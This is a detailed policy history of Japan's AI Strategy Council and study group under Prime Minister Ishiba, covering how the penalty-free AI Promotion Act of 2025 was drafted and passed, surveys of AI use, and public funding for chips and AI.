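# Japan's AI Strategy Council under Prime Minister Ishiba, 2024–2025

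## The council and the work Ishiba inherited in October 2024

The AI Strategy Council (*AI Senryaku Kaigi*) was a panel of eight outside experts that advised the Japanese government on artificial intelligence from May 2023. Shigeru Ishiba, prime minister from 1 October 2024 to October 2025, inherited it from his predecessor, Fumio Kishida. The council met three times during his term, while Japan drafted and passed its first law on AI, the AI Promotion Act of 2025. Three ideas recurred in that work: a law without penalties, the promotion of AI, and a single body to direct policy. In the summer before Ishiba took office, the council and a study group under it had already begun to consider whether Japan needed an AI law.

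### A panel that could advise but not decide

Kishida announced the council on 9 May 2023, at a meeting with six people in their thirties and forties who worked in AI, as Jiji Press reported in *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023). ChatGPT had been out for about six months, and Kishida wondered aloud whether government could keep pace. The council first met two days later.

Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo who works on machine learning, chaired the council. Yoshihiro Kawahara, also an engineer, and Arisa Ema, who studies the social and ethical side of AI, came from the same university. Atsushi Okada was a lawyer at the firm Mori Hamada & Matsumoto. Shinichi Yamaguchi, of the International University of Japan, researched false information online. Hiroaki Kitano ran Sony Research, Kunihiro Tanaka ran the cloud provider Sakura Internet, and Yohei Sadoshima ran the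 creators' agency Cork. All eight were still members in February 2025.

The council could not make rules or give orders to ministries. It was formally an expert meeting on innovation policy. According to the AI Strategy Council's minutes of that first meeting (2023), Kishida gave the detailed work to the AI Strategy Team, a group of officials from several ministries under his adviser Hideki Murai. He wanted the council's discussions to inform the government's yearly strategies and international rule-making.

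The AI Strategy Council sat below the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council. The Chief Cabinet Secretary chaired the higher body and every other minister belonged to it, as the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications shows in its chart *新たなＡＩの検討体制*. The AI Strategy Council's first paper was a provisional list of issues dated 26 May 2023. The ministers dealt with it on 8 June by circulating documents instead of meeting, according to the Promotion Council's minutes (2023).

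Ministers did seek the experts' agreement, though. In April 2024 the council approved the government's new AI guidelines for business by written procedure. The prime minister was an occasional guest. The council's first membership list, *AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿*, includes Kishida for the opening meeting only.

### Guidelines before laws

Most of the council's debate was about soft law versus hard law. Soft law is guidance that creates no legal duty, such as ministry guidelines or technical standards. Hard law is binding legislation, with or without penalties.

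Japan had relied on soft law for AI since the 2010s. The communications ministry published guidelines on AI research in 2017 and on AI use in 2019, and the economy ministry followed in January 2022 with governance guidelines for companies. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says the 2022 guidelines confirmed the soft-law approach as policy. In April 2024 the two ministries merged the older texts into the AI Guidelines for Business, which set ten common principles and add separate advice for AI developers, providers and users. The ministries have kept revising these guidelines, and the latest version as of August 2026 was dated 31 March 2026, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026).

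Officials had practical reasons for this preference. Japan hopes that AI will make up for a shrinking workforce, statutes take longer to write than the technology takes to change, and detailed rules of conduct can discourage companies from new work. CSIS adds a cultural reason, that the Japanese public worries less than Western publics about AI escaping human control in the future. Even if that is so, people can still want protection from harms such as fraud. In an international survey that the council later cited in its Interim Report with the study group, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), only 13 per cent of Japanese respondents thought existing rules were enough to make AI safe to use, the lowest share among the 17 countries, and some 77 per cent wanted regulation.

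People in the system knew well that guidelines often fail to reach small firms and that criminals ignore them. One member of the later study group had explained the guidelines to foreign companies, and found that the companies lost interest once they heard there was no penalty.

Abroad, Japan pursued the same approach through the Hiroshima AI Process, which it launched in 2023 as chair of the G7. By December 2023 the G7 leaders had endorsed voluntary guiding principles for everyone involved in AI and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems. The code's measures include finding and reducing risks before and after release. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, regard the code as the flagship document of the process. In May 2024 Kishida launched a Friends Group of 49 countries and regions that supported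 the process. Japan therefore had a diplomatic reason to keep its domestic policy consistent with the rules it was recommending to others.

### The turn towards legislation in 2024

The first push for binding law came from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). In February 2024 members of a party working group circulated a draft on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems. *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Europe, the United States and China were all moving to regulate such models. The party wanted to require the companies concerned to notify and report to the government. CSIS suggests that the party wanted to spare Japan criticism for lacking proper laws if advanced AI caused trouble in the world, and doubts that danger at home was the main motive. Of the drafters, Okada already sat on the council, and Keiji Tonomura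 and Naoto Ikegai joined its study group that summer.

The government's AI Strategy Team followed with its own paper, *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), in May. It had been looking into the matter since November 2023, after critics objected that voluntary discipline might not reduce risk enough and that fair competition might even require regulation. The team wrote that rules could reassure the public and so widen the use of AI, but that they cost money to follow, could make firms timid, and would be hard to enforce online against developers and providers who ignored them, in Japan or abroad.

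Their tentative answer was "co-regulation", in which a statute fixes the basic duties and public and private experts write the details as guidelines or standards. They applied it unevenly, according to risk:

- For developers of large, high-impact models, the government should consider a law to supplement the guidelines, perhaps with duties to set up risk management and disclose information.
- For small or low-risk developers, it should avoid regulation.
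- For risky uses such as medical devices and self-driving cars, the existing law of each sector should apply, with revisions where necessary.
- For other uses, guidelines would do.

It was difficult to decide which models to regulate. The European Union singled out models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while the United States at the time set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. The Japanese officials warned that size might stop tracking capability, so a numerical limit could soon fail to identify the intended models. They also warned of regulatory capture, because regulators who cannot see inside the systems they regulate may come to depend on the companies that can.

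The AI Strategy Council's minutes of its ninth meeting (2024) show that the council discussed the paper on 22 May 2024 and backed it. The minutes give members' remarks without names. One member expected criticism from some people, and thought much of it would come from people talking past each other until they agreed on what "high risk" meant and which kind of rule suited it.

In July the council set up the AI Institutional Study Group (*AI Seido Kenkyūkai*) to work on the question. Matsuo also chaired this group, with Akiko Murakami, head of Japan's new AI Safety Institute, as his deputy. The other twelve members included law professors, practising lawyers, researchers or managers from Fujitsu, NEC and NTT, and one consumer adviser, Yuka Kakinuma. The group met in private. Under the council's draft decision, *「ＡＩ制度研究会」の設置について（案）* (2024), the chair would publish minutes but could withhold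 some or all of them.

Kishida came to the first meeting, a joint session with the council on 2 August 2024, and called it the practical start of the debate on whether to legislate. There he laid down four principles, which appear in the minutes of the joint session (2024):

1. Balance the response to risk with the promotion of innovation. Guidelines should remain the base, with further measures in proportion to the risk.
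2. Design the system flexibly enough to keep up with changes in technology and business.
3. Make it interoperable with other countries' systems and faithful to international guidelines, so that a company can move between markets without facing incompatible demands.
4. Have the government buy and use AI properly itself, because its practice influences everyone else's.

Because guidelines were already in place as a base, the study group had to decide only whether to add legislation and how extensive it should be. It was not choosing between a Japanese version of the EU's AI Act and no action at all.

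Members disagreed about how far to regulate AI. One proposed that developers of AI models report regularly on how they manage risk, and report serious incidents when they happen, with the state monitoring the results. Another feared that rules stricter than America's would leave no reason to develop AI in Japan. A third pressed for checks on software that ranks job applicants, which might be inaccurate or unfair, and thought privacy law alone could not deal with these problems. Another proposal was to include a review clause like the one in Japan's personal information law, which comes up for revision every three years. Matsuo relayed the view from the council that a small start would be enough if it did not come too late.

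### Whom the study group heard

Three hearings followed within three weeks. The study group heard fifteen people and organisations, all of whom it lists in the Interim Report.

On 23 August the study group heard from the University of Tokyo law professor Joji Shishido, the lawyer Takayuki Matsuo, the education company Benesse, the City of Kobe and the research network AI Japan. Kobe had passed its own AI ordinance in March 2024 and had some experience to report. Benesse builds services for customers on AI systems developed by others, and the study group expected such firms to become more common. In slides for the same day, *AIをめぐる法制度に関する一考察*, Kentaro Torisawa (2024) of the state-run institute NICT argued that the risks had already arrived. NICT estimated that about a tenth of the rescue requests posted on X during the Noto Peninsula earthquake were fake. Torisawa proposed a technical remedy,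 arguing that only generative AI could cope with the volume of material that misused generative AI would produce.

ABEJA and Preferred Networks, two Japanese AI developers, appeared at the 10 September hearing alongside Yamato Transport, a delivery company, and the Japanese committee that works on international AI standards.

Google, Microsoft Japan and Meta gave evidence to the study group on 12 September, as did the telecoms group NTT, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and Osamu Sudo, a professor at Chuo University. The study group's minutes (2024) show that the hearing lasted two hours and twenty minutes, far longer than any of the council's sessions with a prime minister.

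Nine of the fifteen witnesses were companies. None was a consumer organisation, trade union or artists' association, although Kakinuma represented consumers on the study group and Sadoshima represented creators on the council. It made sense to hear the three big American firms, since they would have been the obvious subjects of any reporting duty for large models. But this mix meant that more witnesses were concerned with the burden of regulation than with the harm it might prevent.

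### From October to December

All of this had ended before Ishiba became prime minister on 1 October. The experts stayed on, but Minoru Kiuchi replaced Sanae Takaichi as the minister responsible for science and technology. Ishiba called an early general election for 27 October, and the LDP and its partner Komeito lost their majority in the House of Representatives. The government then needed votes from outside the coalition to pass any bill in that chamber, including one on AI.

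The study group was running late by this time. In August Matsuo had promised an interim report for the autumn, and on 30 September the lawyers Fujii and Tsunoda (2024), in *NIALSにおける「AIラウンドテーブル」の概要報告*, still expected it that season. But neither the study group nor the council held a formal meeting for fifteen weeks, from 12 September to 26 December. The change of government and the election are a plausible cause, though the December minutes contain no explanation.

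In the meantime, the two ministries updated the business guidelines on 22 November, and the education and science ministry secured money for AI research in the supplementary budget. The G7 countries agreed on a framework for companies to report how they follow the Hiroshima code of conduct, and the Friends Group grew to 55 members. In December the Cabinet Office prepared an outline of the AI bill for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills before they go to parliament. *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案の概要* (2025), a copy of the outline later published on a lawyer's website, already contained a national AI plan and a headquarters for AI policy under a provisional name. The council approved the draft report only on 26 December, so officials seem to have been drafting the bill while the experts were still working.

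The study group met on its own that day, then joined the council for the first session under Ishiba. The December session ran from 10:00 to 10:30, according to its minutes (2024), and the June session ran from 18:30 to 19:00, according to the minutes of the council's fourteenth meeting, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). The February session was apparently also scheduled to last 30 minutes.

| Date | Agenda | Did Ishiba attend? |
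|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 (joint session with the study group) | Draft Interim Report | Yes |
| 4 February 2025 (joint session with the study group) | Interim Report, for adoption | Apparently not |
| 2 June 2025 | The AI Promotion Act; the AI part of the draft Integrated Innovation Strategy 2025 | Yes |

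## The choice of a law without penalties

On 26 December 2024, the council and the study group approved a draft Interim Report recommending that Japan pass an AI law. They wanted the government to have a clear legal role in dealing with AI risks but to rely mainly on companies' voluntary efforts. The resulting AI Promotion Act gives companies duties but contains no penalties.

### The reasoning in the Interim Report

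The experts started from the laws Japan already had. The Interim Report lists fourteen risks from AI and the main statutes that apply to each. For example, criminal law covers fraud with an imitated voice, and product liability law covers a self-driving car that malfunctions. The report also describes three cases from Japan that fell under existing offences: pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in, a computer virus made with generative AI, and a swindle that used an AI-generated woman.

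The table lists statutes relevant to each risk, but being listed does not mean that a statute controls the risk. In the draft report, the entry for suicide after becoming absorbed in conversations with AI was "none". The final version lists the Basic Act on Suicide Countermeasures, which covers prevention policy and does not regulate chatbots. The only risk still marked "none" was loss of human control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a person. The experts proposed no specific rule for this risk, but they recommended that the government consider whether to regulate any AI likely to cause serious harm to people, society or national security.

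The experts then considered penalties, which let public authorities force people to comply. But lawmakers must define exactly what they are punishing, which takes time and makes the law less flexible. The experts also shared the government's earlier fear that rules would make companies timid, and thought Japanese companies especially prone to this because of their reputation for obeying the law. They gave no data for this claim. It is also a weaker reason to exempt foreign companies from penalties, and they supply much of the generative AI that people use in Japan.

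Guidelines avoid these problems but depend on goodwill. The experts therefore saw value in a law that states duties without penalties, arguing that a statutory duty would still influence companies in Japan and abroad. The final text changed the draft's description of such laws from "without regulation" to "without penalties", which is more accurate because a legal duty is itself a form of regulation.

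They concluded that the government should regulate by law only where it could not expect companies to act on their own. Under the new law, it should:

- write guidelines that follow the Hiroshima AI Process;
- collect information on how companies develop and use AI;
- investigate when AI causes a serious problem or is likely to, then advise the companies involved and inform the public.

Officials cannot investigate without information from companies, so the experts wanted a legal basis for requesting it. They also wanted the law to cover foreign companies, because exempting them could disadvantage Japanese competitors.

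In May 2024, the government's AI Strategy Team suggested possible duties for developers of large, high-impact models, but the Interim Report has no separate category for these models. The experts shared the team's doubts about using size to identify them and left the choice of criteria for further study. On 20 January 2025, the United States revoked the order that contained its reporting threshold, which removed one of the two foreign examples Japanese officials had been studying.

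Public distrust was an important part of the case for legislation. In a survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 13 per cent of Japanese respondents trusted existing rules, compared with 30 per cent in the United States, 39 per cent in Germany and 74 per cent in China, according to the Cabinet Office's summary of the bill. Regulation was wanted by 77 per cent of Japanese respondents, more than in any of those three countries, though Japan was only in the middle of the 17 countries on this question. KPMG published the survey in 2023, before Japan issued its AI Guidelines for Business.

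These figures do not show what kind of regulation people wanted. In another survey in the Interim Report, 66 per cent of 4,000 respondents asked the government for stronger legal measures against misuse of AI and AI-related crime, the most common request. A law that lets officials give advice does not obviously meet that request.

Officials also hoped that reassurance would increase the use of AI. Their December 2024 outline of the bill cited a *Yomiuri Shimbun* poll on the spread of AI. About 80 per cent of people who had used it felt more hope than anxiety, while about 70 per cent of those who had not used it felt more anxiety. The officials concluded that Japan had to relieve these fears. But people who already like AI are more likely to try it, so the poll cannot show that better rules would persuade others to use it.

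### Approval on 26 December

At the study group's meeting that morning, according to its minutes (2024), one member opposed starting with penalties, arguing that they would make people focus on the details of each duty. The member preferred to begin with a flexible law and consider the next stage once it was in operation.

Another member said that hard law has a large effect on foreign companies, and that the group should also consider consumers when deciding whether Japan needed it. Industry was most concerned about incident reports and how much companies would have to disclose. Members also described companies that already followed the standards of the EU's AI Act because it was the strictest. If that is common, a lenient Japanese law helps companies that also sell in Europe only a little, though it still helps those that sell only in Japan.

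In the joint session with Ishiba, one member described frauds that consumers already faced, including investment scams that used deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and online shops that took money and sent nothing. The member asked for strict legal regulation of such fraud and better consumer education.

Another member wanted the government to enforce existing law first. Japanese employers were starting to follow American companies in using AI for recruitment, even though critics considered some of these systems unscientific and potentially discriminatory. The member was particularly worried about software that is supposed to read emotions from applicants' faces, which the EU bans in workplaces and schools with limited exceptions. Japan had helped write the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which people should be able to challenge AI decisions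 that harm them. The member doubted that Japanese recruiters followed this principle, and asked the Cabinet Office to lead checks because some ministries were less active than others.

A member who spoke for business supported the draft and wanted to keep existing law and guidelines as the base, identify any risks they did not cover industry by industry, and only then discuss hard law. In this member's view, the government would set the goals and industry would work out the detailed rules.

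The draft assigned fraud to criminal law and the use of AI in hiring to employment and anti-discrimination law, so members could approve it without agreeing on how strict the government should be. The minutes of the joint session record no objections. Matsuo said afterwards that the plan went beyond a simple choice between hard and soft law, since the government would have some power to investigate. Ishiba told ministers to prepare a bill quickly and promised that the government would investigate malicious cases and collect information from AI developers. Jiji Press reported that day that the government could submit the bill as early as the 2025 ordinary session of the Diet, Japan's parliament.

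### The public consultation

The Cabinet Office consulted the public from 27 December to 23 January and received 4,557 comments. About 2,000 individuals sent just over 4,000 of them, and 38 companies and other organisations sent 340, according to the minutes of the February session, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025).

About three-quarters of the individuals' comments concerned subjects such as false information and regulation. Organisations often asked the government to avoid excessive investigations or third-party certification, and to keep its rules consistent with those abroad. A comment on regulation could be for or against it, so these totals do not measure how many people wanted penalties.

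The secretariat listed the main changes for the members:

- It updated the report for the new American executive orders and for work by Japanese ministries.
- It revised the table of risks and added labour laws and the suicide prevention law.
- It gave examples of what the future guidelines might contain, based on the Hiroshima principles.
- It mentioned that some countries require companies to tell customers when a service uses AI, or to label AI-generated content.
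- It added a sentence on the importance of retraining and AI literacy.

The secretariat said none of this changed the substance, and a comparison of the two versions supports that. On labelling, for instance, the experts wrote only that Japan should watch what other countries were doing. A smaller edit added human rights, particularly privacy, to the principles officials must respect when asking companies for information.

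On 4 February 2025 the council and the study group adopted the final report, again without objection. One member said innovation and regulation need not conflict, but that when they do, the state's duty to protect people's lives, property and rights can outweigh short-term innovation. Another repeated the call for stronger consumer rights against discrimination, privacy violations and fraud. Business again supported the report. Kiuchi, the minister responsible, said the government would aim to submit a bill in the current Diet session.

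### How far the drafting had gone

The bill was well advanced at least a few weeks before the council saw the draft report. A Cabinet Office paper from November 2024 explaining the bill to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau already had sections on basic policies, a national strategy and a headquarters. Only the names of the last two were blank.

The December outline filled in those names and tasked the government with writing guidelines and investigating harm to people's rights. None of the planned chapters dealt with penalties. Officials modelled the bill on a 2014 law to promote health and medical research, which covers everything from research to practical use. The January 2025 version explained the bill article by article, before the experts had adopted their final report. The Cabinet Office wanted a cabinet decision in late February 2025 and kept to that timetable.

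The public therefore had little chance to change the basic design. The officials may still have considered the experts' views, because the study group had been discussing the subject since August and the Cabinet Office was involved in both processes. At least one important provision seems to have come late. In the December outline, businesses' only duty was to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries. The draft Interim Report recommended a legal basis for asking companies to cooperate, and the final Act made cooperation a duty.

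### What the Act requires

The main provisions on risk are brief. This table follows the English version of the AI Promotion Act (2025) on the government's Japanese Law Translation website.

| Provision | Content |
|---|---|
| Article 3(4) | Improper development or use of AI can lead to crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, so transparency and other safeguards are necessary. |
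| Article 7 | Businesses should try to make active use of AI, and must cooperate with national and local government measures. |
| Article 13 | The national government must issue guidelines in line with international norms. |
| Article 16 | The national government must collect information, analyse cases in which AI infringes people's rights and interests, and consider countermeasures. It must then give guidance, advice or information, or take other necessary measures. |
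| Article 25(2) | The AI Strategy Headquarters may ask private parties for cooperation when it has a particular need. |
| Supplementary Article 2 | The government must review how the Act is working and make any changes it finds necessary. |

Article 7 applies to anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, and to anyone who uses AI in business. It covers both a bank with a customer chatbot and the company that built the underlying model. The Act has no threshold for size or computing power.

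Under the Act, businesses "must" cooperate, while universities, other research bodies and ordinary citizens need only try to. Kyodo News reported in *Japan's 1st law to promote safe AI use, development enacted* (2025) that the government could require companies to help with investigations into misuse. But the Act does not let officials enter a company's premises, order it to withdraw a service, or fine it for refusing to answer.

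Publicity is the closest thing to a sanction. *Japan passes AI law targeting misuse risks* (Yeni Şafak, 2025) reports that the government can publicly name companies. The Act does not say this explicitly, so the legal basis is presumably the Article 16 power to provide information. Publicity could hurt a well-known company with many Japanese customers but would matter much less to an anonymous website.

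The guidelines under Article 13 remain soft law. *日本初の「AI法」が成立* (White & Case, 2026) describes the Act as no great departure from Japan's earlier policy and contrasts it with the EU's broad duties and high fines. The main legal change is that statute now requires companies to cooperate and the government to investigate.

### Passage through the Diet

The cabinet submitted the bill to the House of Representatives, the lower house, on 28 February 2025, according to the policy database Digital Policy Alert, *Japan* (2025). Matsuo appeared there as an expert witness and later told the council he had said that Japan had much room to grow because it lagged in digitalisation and AI use. According to Kiuchi, the main issues in the Diet included human-centred AI, innovation policy, government use of AI, training, and risks such as deepfakes and discrimination.

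The lower house approved the bill in April. The House of Councillors, the upper house, took it up in a plenary session on 16 May, according to *Japan’s House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (The Japan News, 2025), and passed it by majority vote on 28 May. Two opposition parties, the Constitutional Democratic Party and Nippon Ishin no Kai, joined the governing bloc in supporting it, according to a Jiji report in Tuoi Tre News, *Japan enacts bill on AI development, risks* (2025). The Act was promulgated on 4 June, and the duties in Articles 7, 13 and 16 took effect that day.

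Committees in both houses attached supplementary resolutions, which are statements of how the Diet wants the government to apply a law and are not legally binding. In its resolution of 24 April, the lower house committee called for research on AI alignment, meaning work to make AI act in line with human values and purposes. It also asked for strict action under existing laws against deepfake pornography, especially where it involved images of children.

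The upper house committee's resolution of 27 May repeated these points and had twenty in all. Several of them concerned enforcement:

- Investigators should protect trade secrets and avoid excessive burdens on companies.
- The government should collect information quickly from companies and users, and build a system to detect incidents early.
- It should consider effective measures against foreign companies and against any company that does not follow its guidance or advice.
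- If new risks prove difficult to handle under existing laws and guidelines, it should consider regulation that becomes stricter as the risk increases.

The committee evidently thought some companies might not cooperate. In its resolution, it left open stricter rules but did not ask for immediate penalties.

### Weak enforcement and the case for leniency

At the council's meeting on 2 June, one member acknowledged that views differed on the Act's weak enforcement, but argued that the government should use the lack of penalties as a strength. According to the minutes, this member had seen authorities hesitate to act forcefully on new technologies when it was unclear whether anyone had broken the law, even when the law contained penalties. Without penalties, the member argued, officials could raise problems earlier and companies could discuss them without fear. The member wanted the AI Strategy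 Headquarters to take on problems that cross several areas of law, conduct in a legal grey area, and matters that Japan had mostly left to civil disputes.

A law without penalties might work for AI hiring, for example. A system that ranks applicants can raise questions of privacy, employment law and discrimination at once, and an employer may not know exactly how the system works. Officials can ask about it under Article 16 without first establishing that anyone has committed an offence. An employer that faces no fine has less reason to hide a mistake, and the government can use the answers to improve its guidelines.

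The argument applies poorly to people who make sexual deepfakes or run fake shops. They have no interest in cooperating with the Cabinet Office, so the police still have to rely on criminal law. It is also uncertain how large foreign developers would respond. They may value their reputation in Japan, but one study group member had already seen foreign companies lose interest in the business guidelines on hearing that there was no penalty. A statutory duty may influence them more than a guideline, though the experts had no direct evidence of this.

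Japan could also have passed a law that lets officials begin with advice and keep orders and penalties for companies that refuse to comply, as its personal information law does. The member's argument therefore supports starting gently more than it supports having no penalties at all. A stronger reason for leaving penalties out in 2025 is that the government did not yet know which conduct it would need to punish. Investigations could help it find out, provided that companies answered.

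Ishiba told the same meeting that the state would need to investigate when AI infringed people's rights or interests, and to guide or advise companies where necessary. Hideto Kawasaki, a parliamentary vice-minister at the communications ministry, wanted these investigations to draw on the reports companies were already submitting under the Hiroshima AI Process. This would spare companies from reporting the same things twice, but it would make officials more dependent on what companies chose to disclose.

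The Act's review clause gives the government a way to add penalties later if cooperation fails. It has no deadline, unlike the three-year review that one member proposed in August 2024.

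## The emphasis on promotion and investment

A law without penalties removes one reason for companies to avoid AI, but it does not provide training in using AI or funding to build it. Under the heading of promotion, the government spent public money to get people and public bodies to use AI and to help Japan build more of its own. The council discussed use and development, but ministers and officials made most of the spending decisions outside it.

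### Getting people and government to use AI

The council and the study group thought that Japan used too little AI. The Interim Report cited communications ministry surveys in which 9.1 per cent of individuals in Japan used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) and 46.8 per cent of companies used it at work. The ministry has since repeated the surveys. The table gives the results in per cent by Japanese fiscal year, which starts in April.

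| Group and fiscal year | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, 2023 | 9.1 | 46.3 | 34.6 | 56.3 |
| Individuals, 2024 | 26.7 | 68.8 | 59.2 | 81.2 |
| Individuals, 2025 | 58.8 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 93.6 |
| Companies, 2023 | 46.8 | 84.7 | 72.7 | 84.4 |
| Companies, 2024 | 55.2 | 90.6 | 90.3 | 95.8 |
| Companies, 2025 | 86.4 | 90.9 | 91.6 | 98.1 |

The newest figures come from the chapters on individuals and companies in the ministry's 2026 white paper. Japanese companies have nearly caught up with American and German ones. The figure for individuals is slightly inflated because the ministry added teenagers to the latest survey; among people aged 20 and over, it was 52.2 per cent.

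The growth is hard to credit to policy, because the share of individuals using AI had almost tripled before the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act, and use rose in the other three countries too. Japanese users most often said they used AI because it was free or cheap.

The survey also counts anyone who has ever tried generative AI. About three in ten Japanese users use it almost every day, compared with more than four in ten in each of the other countries. Microsoft estimated that 22.5 per cent of Japan's working-age population was using AI in early 2026, compared with 31.3 per cent in the United States and 16.4 per cent in China, according to Cabinet Office slides from July 2026. The survey and Microsoft's estimates give such different results for China that comparisons between countries must depend on the method.

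Officials had hoped that a law would reassure people and so encourage more of them to use AI. The evidence for this is mixed. In one survey in the Interim Report, 620 people who were unsure about generative AI or did not want to use it said what might change their minds. About 22 per cent chose each of the three most popular answers: a system for monitoring AI, a way to tell fact from falsehood, and rules on privacy. But when the ministry later asked people why they did not use AI to produce text, 42.4 per cent said they had no need for it and 38.8 per cent said they did not know how. Only 10.4 per cent were worried about leaks, security or safety. A useful application or a lesson would probably do more than a law to get most of these people to use AI.

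The experts feared that low use of AI would make Japan less competitive, and proposed that the government start by using AI itself. Officials could then provide better services with less work, and others could learn from their experience what AI was good for and where to be careful. Because the government is also a large customer, stating what it expected of the AI it bought would give developers a commercial reason to make their products safer. Private buyers could follow the same guidelines. This gave the government some influence over companies without penalties.

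The experts also described what can go wrong when officials trust a system too much. Michigan's unemployment agency began using software to detect fraud in 2013. Over two years, the software had an error rate of 93 per cent, and the agency wrongly accused 20,000 people. The experts therefore advised caution wherever a decision could seriously affect people's rights.

Government use of AI was already one of Kishida's four principles, but Japan still had no guidelines specifically for buying it when the experts wrote their report. The Digital Agency, which runs the government's digital services, issued them on 27 May 2025. Earlier that month it had given all its own staff access to a generative AI test environment, which it planned to extend to other ministries. In December 2025 Ishiba's successor, Sanae Takaichi, ordered that more than 100,000 officials have access to Gennai, the government's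 AI service, from May 2026, according to a Digital Agency paper.

### Building AI in Japan

Developing AI takes large amounts of data and computing power, which start-ups can rarely afford. The experts wanted the government to provide more of both, train more researchers and keep funding basic science. Much of this work was already under way. By the end of 2024 the economy ministry was aiming to have 60 exaflops (60 quintillion calculations a second) of computing capacity for AI developers by March 2028. It had set money aside for this in the supplementary budgets of fiscal 2022 and 2023, under Kishida.

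The council held its fullest discussion of what Japan should build on 2 June 2025, five days after the Act passed. Five of the eight members attended. Kiuchi asked them how AI would change daily life and industry, and what people should protect as it advanced.

One member thought the government had acted correctly so far and should now go on the offensive with its own strategy. According to the minutes, this member had heard from the head of a large recruitment company that American employers were advertising fewer office jobs, especially for programmers. Japan was short of workers, particularly outside the big cities, so the member thought it was better placed than any other country to benefit from generative AI and from robots that use AI.

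This argument has a gap, because a chatbot that can do a programmer's work does not help a farm or care home that cannot find staff. Robots could help, which is why they matter so much to the Japanese case for AI. But they have to work safely around people and handle unfamiliar places, which is harder than producing text.

Another member did not think the law was the main obstacle. Some AI policies had stalled even where there was no legal problem, and the member attributed this to social causes. In the member's view, success would depend on training, data sharing, financial incentives and changing people's attitudes. If the member is right, light regulation will not be enough to make Japan a leader in AI.

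The sharpest conflict of interests concerned manga and anime. A member who spoke from experience of the entertainment business said the industry was becoming a major exporter but suffered from long hours and a shortage of workers. AI could help with both, yet many creators opposed it. The member blamed this partly on a lack of understanding, but also gave two reasons to take their concerns seriously:

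- Rules on copyright and other rights had not kept up with the technology.
- Developers had not trained AI well enough on the fine detail of Japanese drawing and animation, so creators feared that it would lower the quality of their work.

The member said Chinese and American developers were rapidly training AI on Japanese manga and anime, while Japan held back out of consideration for its creators. South Korean webtoons (comics made for smartphones) were also gaining ground, because companies rather than individuals produce them and are keener to adopt AI. The member wanted clearer guidelines on rights, and a shared training dataset that would let creators lead in adapting AI to their work.

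As the member described it, AI developers in Japan and abroad may train on such works freely. This helps Japanese developers but gives them no advantage over their foreign rivals. Stricter rules could protect creators, but would leave foreign developers further ahead if they bound only companies in Japan. The minutes record no reply, and no other member spoke for creators who object to training altogether. The council had little say in the matter because the experts had left copyright to the ministries and agencies already working on it.

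At the same session, a member raised the problem of disinformation, warning that anyone could now make convincing fakes and that social media and video sites had strongly influenced elections in Japan since 2024. The member said that these platforms, combined with AI, could weaken the foundations of democracy. The member called for a strategy combining technology, law and education, and wanted Japan to develop its own tools for detecting fakes for reasons of national security.

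Matsuo added an economic reason, Japan's "digital deficit". Japan pays foreign companies far more for digital services than it earns from them, and the gap reached ¥5.4 trillion in fiscal 2023. He hoped that new start-ups and better training at universities and technical colleges would help close it.

Ishiba then instructed ministers on the AI Basic Plan, the national plan that the Act requires. He asked for a clear picture of how AI would change people's lives, especially in the regions. He also told them to include measures to make Japan more competitive in physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. He said Japan was already strong in this field and that physical AI would help with the labor shortage.

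The order took up the member's argument about robots, but the government's interest in them was older. Ishiba had spoken at the December session about robots and self-driving vehicles for factories and the regions, and the minutes show that Matsuo had named robots, medicine and disaster prevention as priorities. The economy ministry already had money for robot AI in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024.

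### Public money for AI and chips

Ishiba promised the largest sum before the council had met under him. According to The Star's *Japan PM pledges fresh US$65bil aid for chips, AI* (2024), he promised more than $65 billion in public support for semiconductors and AI by fiscal 2030. The cabinet approved the plan on 22 November 2024 as part of an economic package.

The economy ministry (METI) set out the details in *第1回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2024). The support comes to more than ¥10 trillion over seven years. About ¥6 trillion is for subsidies and commissioned research. At least ¥4 trillion is for financial support such as investment and loan guarantees, part of which the government could recover or never have to pay out.

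The government hopes that this will lead to more than ¥50 trillion of public and private investment over ten years. Officials based the estimate on Kyushu, in southern Japan, where manufacturers increased their investment by 80 per cent in fiscal 2023 after the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC decided to build a factory there. One regional boom around a chip factory is weak evidence for the whole country, and even weaker evidence for AI software, which needs fewer local suppliers.

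Most of the first instalment went to chips. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, together with unspent money from existing funds, provided about ¥1.6 trillion:

- about ¥1 trillion for research and development, mainly on next-generation chips but also on AI models for robots;
- about ¥0.5 trillion for factories making advanced chips;
- about ¥0.1 trillion for supplies of older types of chip.

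The Cabinet Office separately counted only ¥165.3 billion in AI spending across all ministries in that supplementary budget, according to its summary of the following year's package.

Ishiba also did not spend more on chips at first than Kishida had. Under Kishida, the economy ministry's (METI's) supplementary budgets for chips were ¥0.77 trillion in fiscal 2021, ¥1.30 trillion in fiscal 2022 and ¥1.99 trillion in fiscal 2023. Ishiba added a multi-year commitment so that companies could plan ahead. METI was already preparing the bill to finance the mass production of next-generation chips, on Kishida's instructions, before Ishiba took office.

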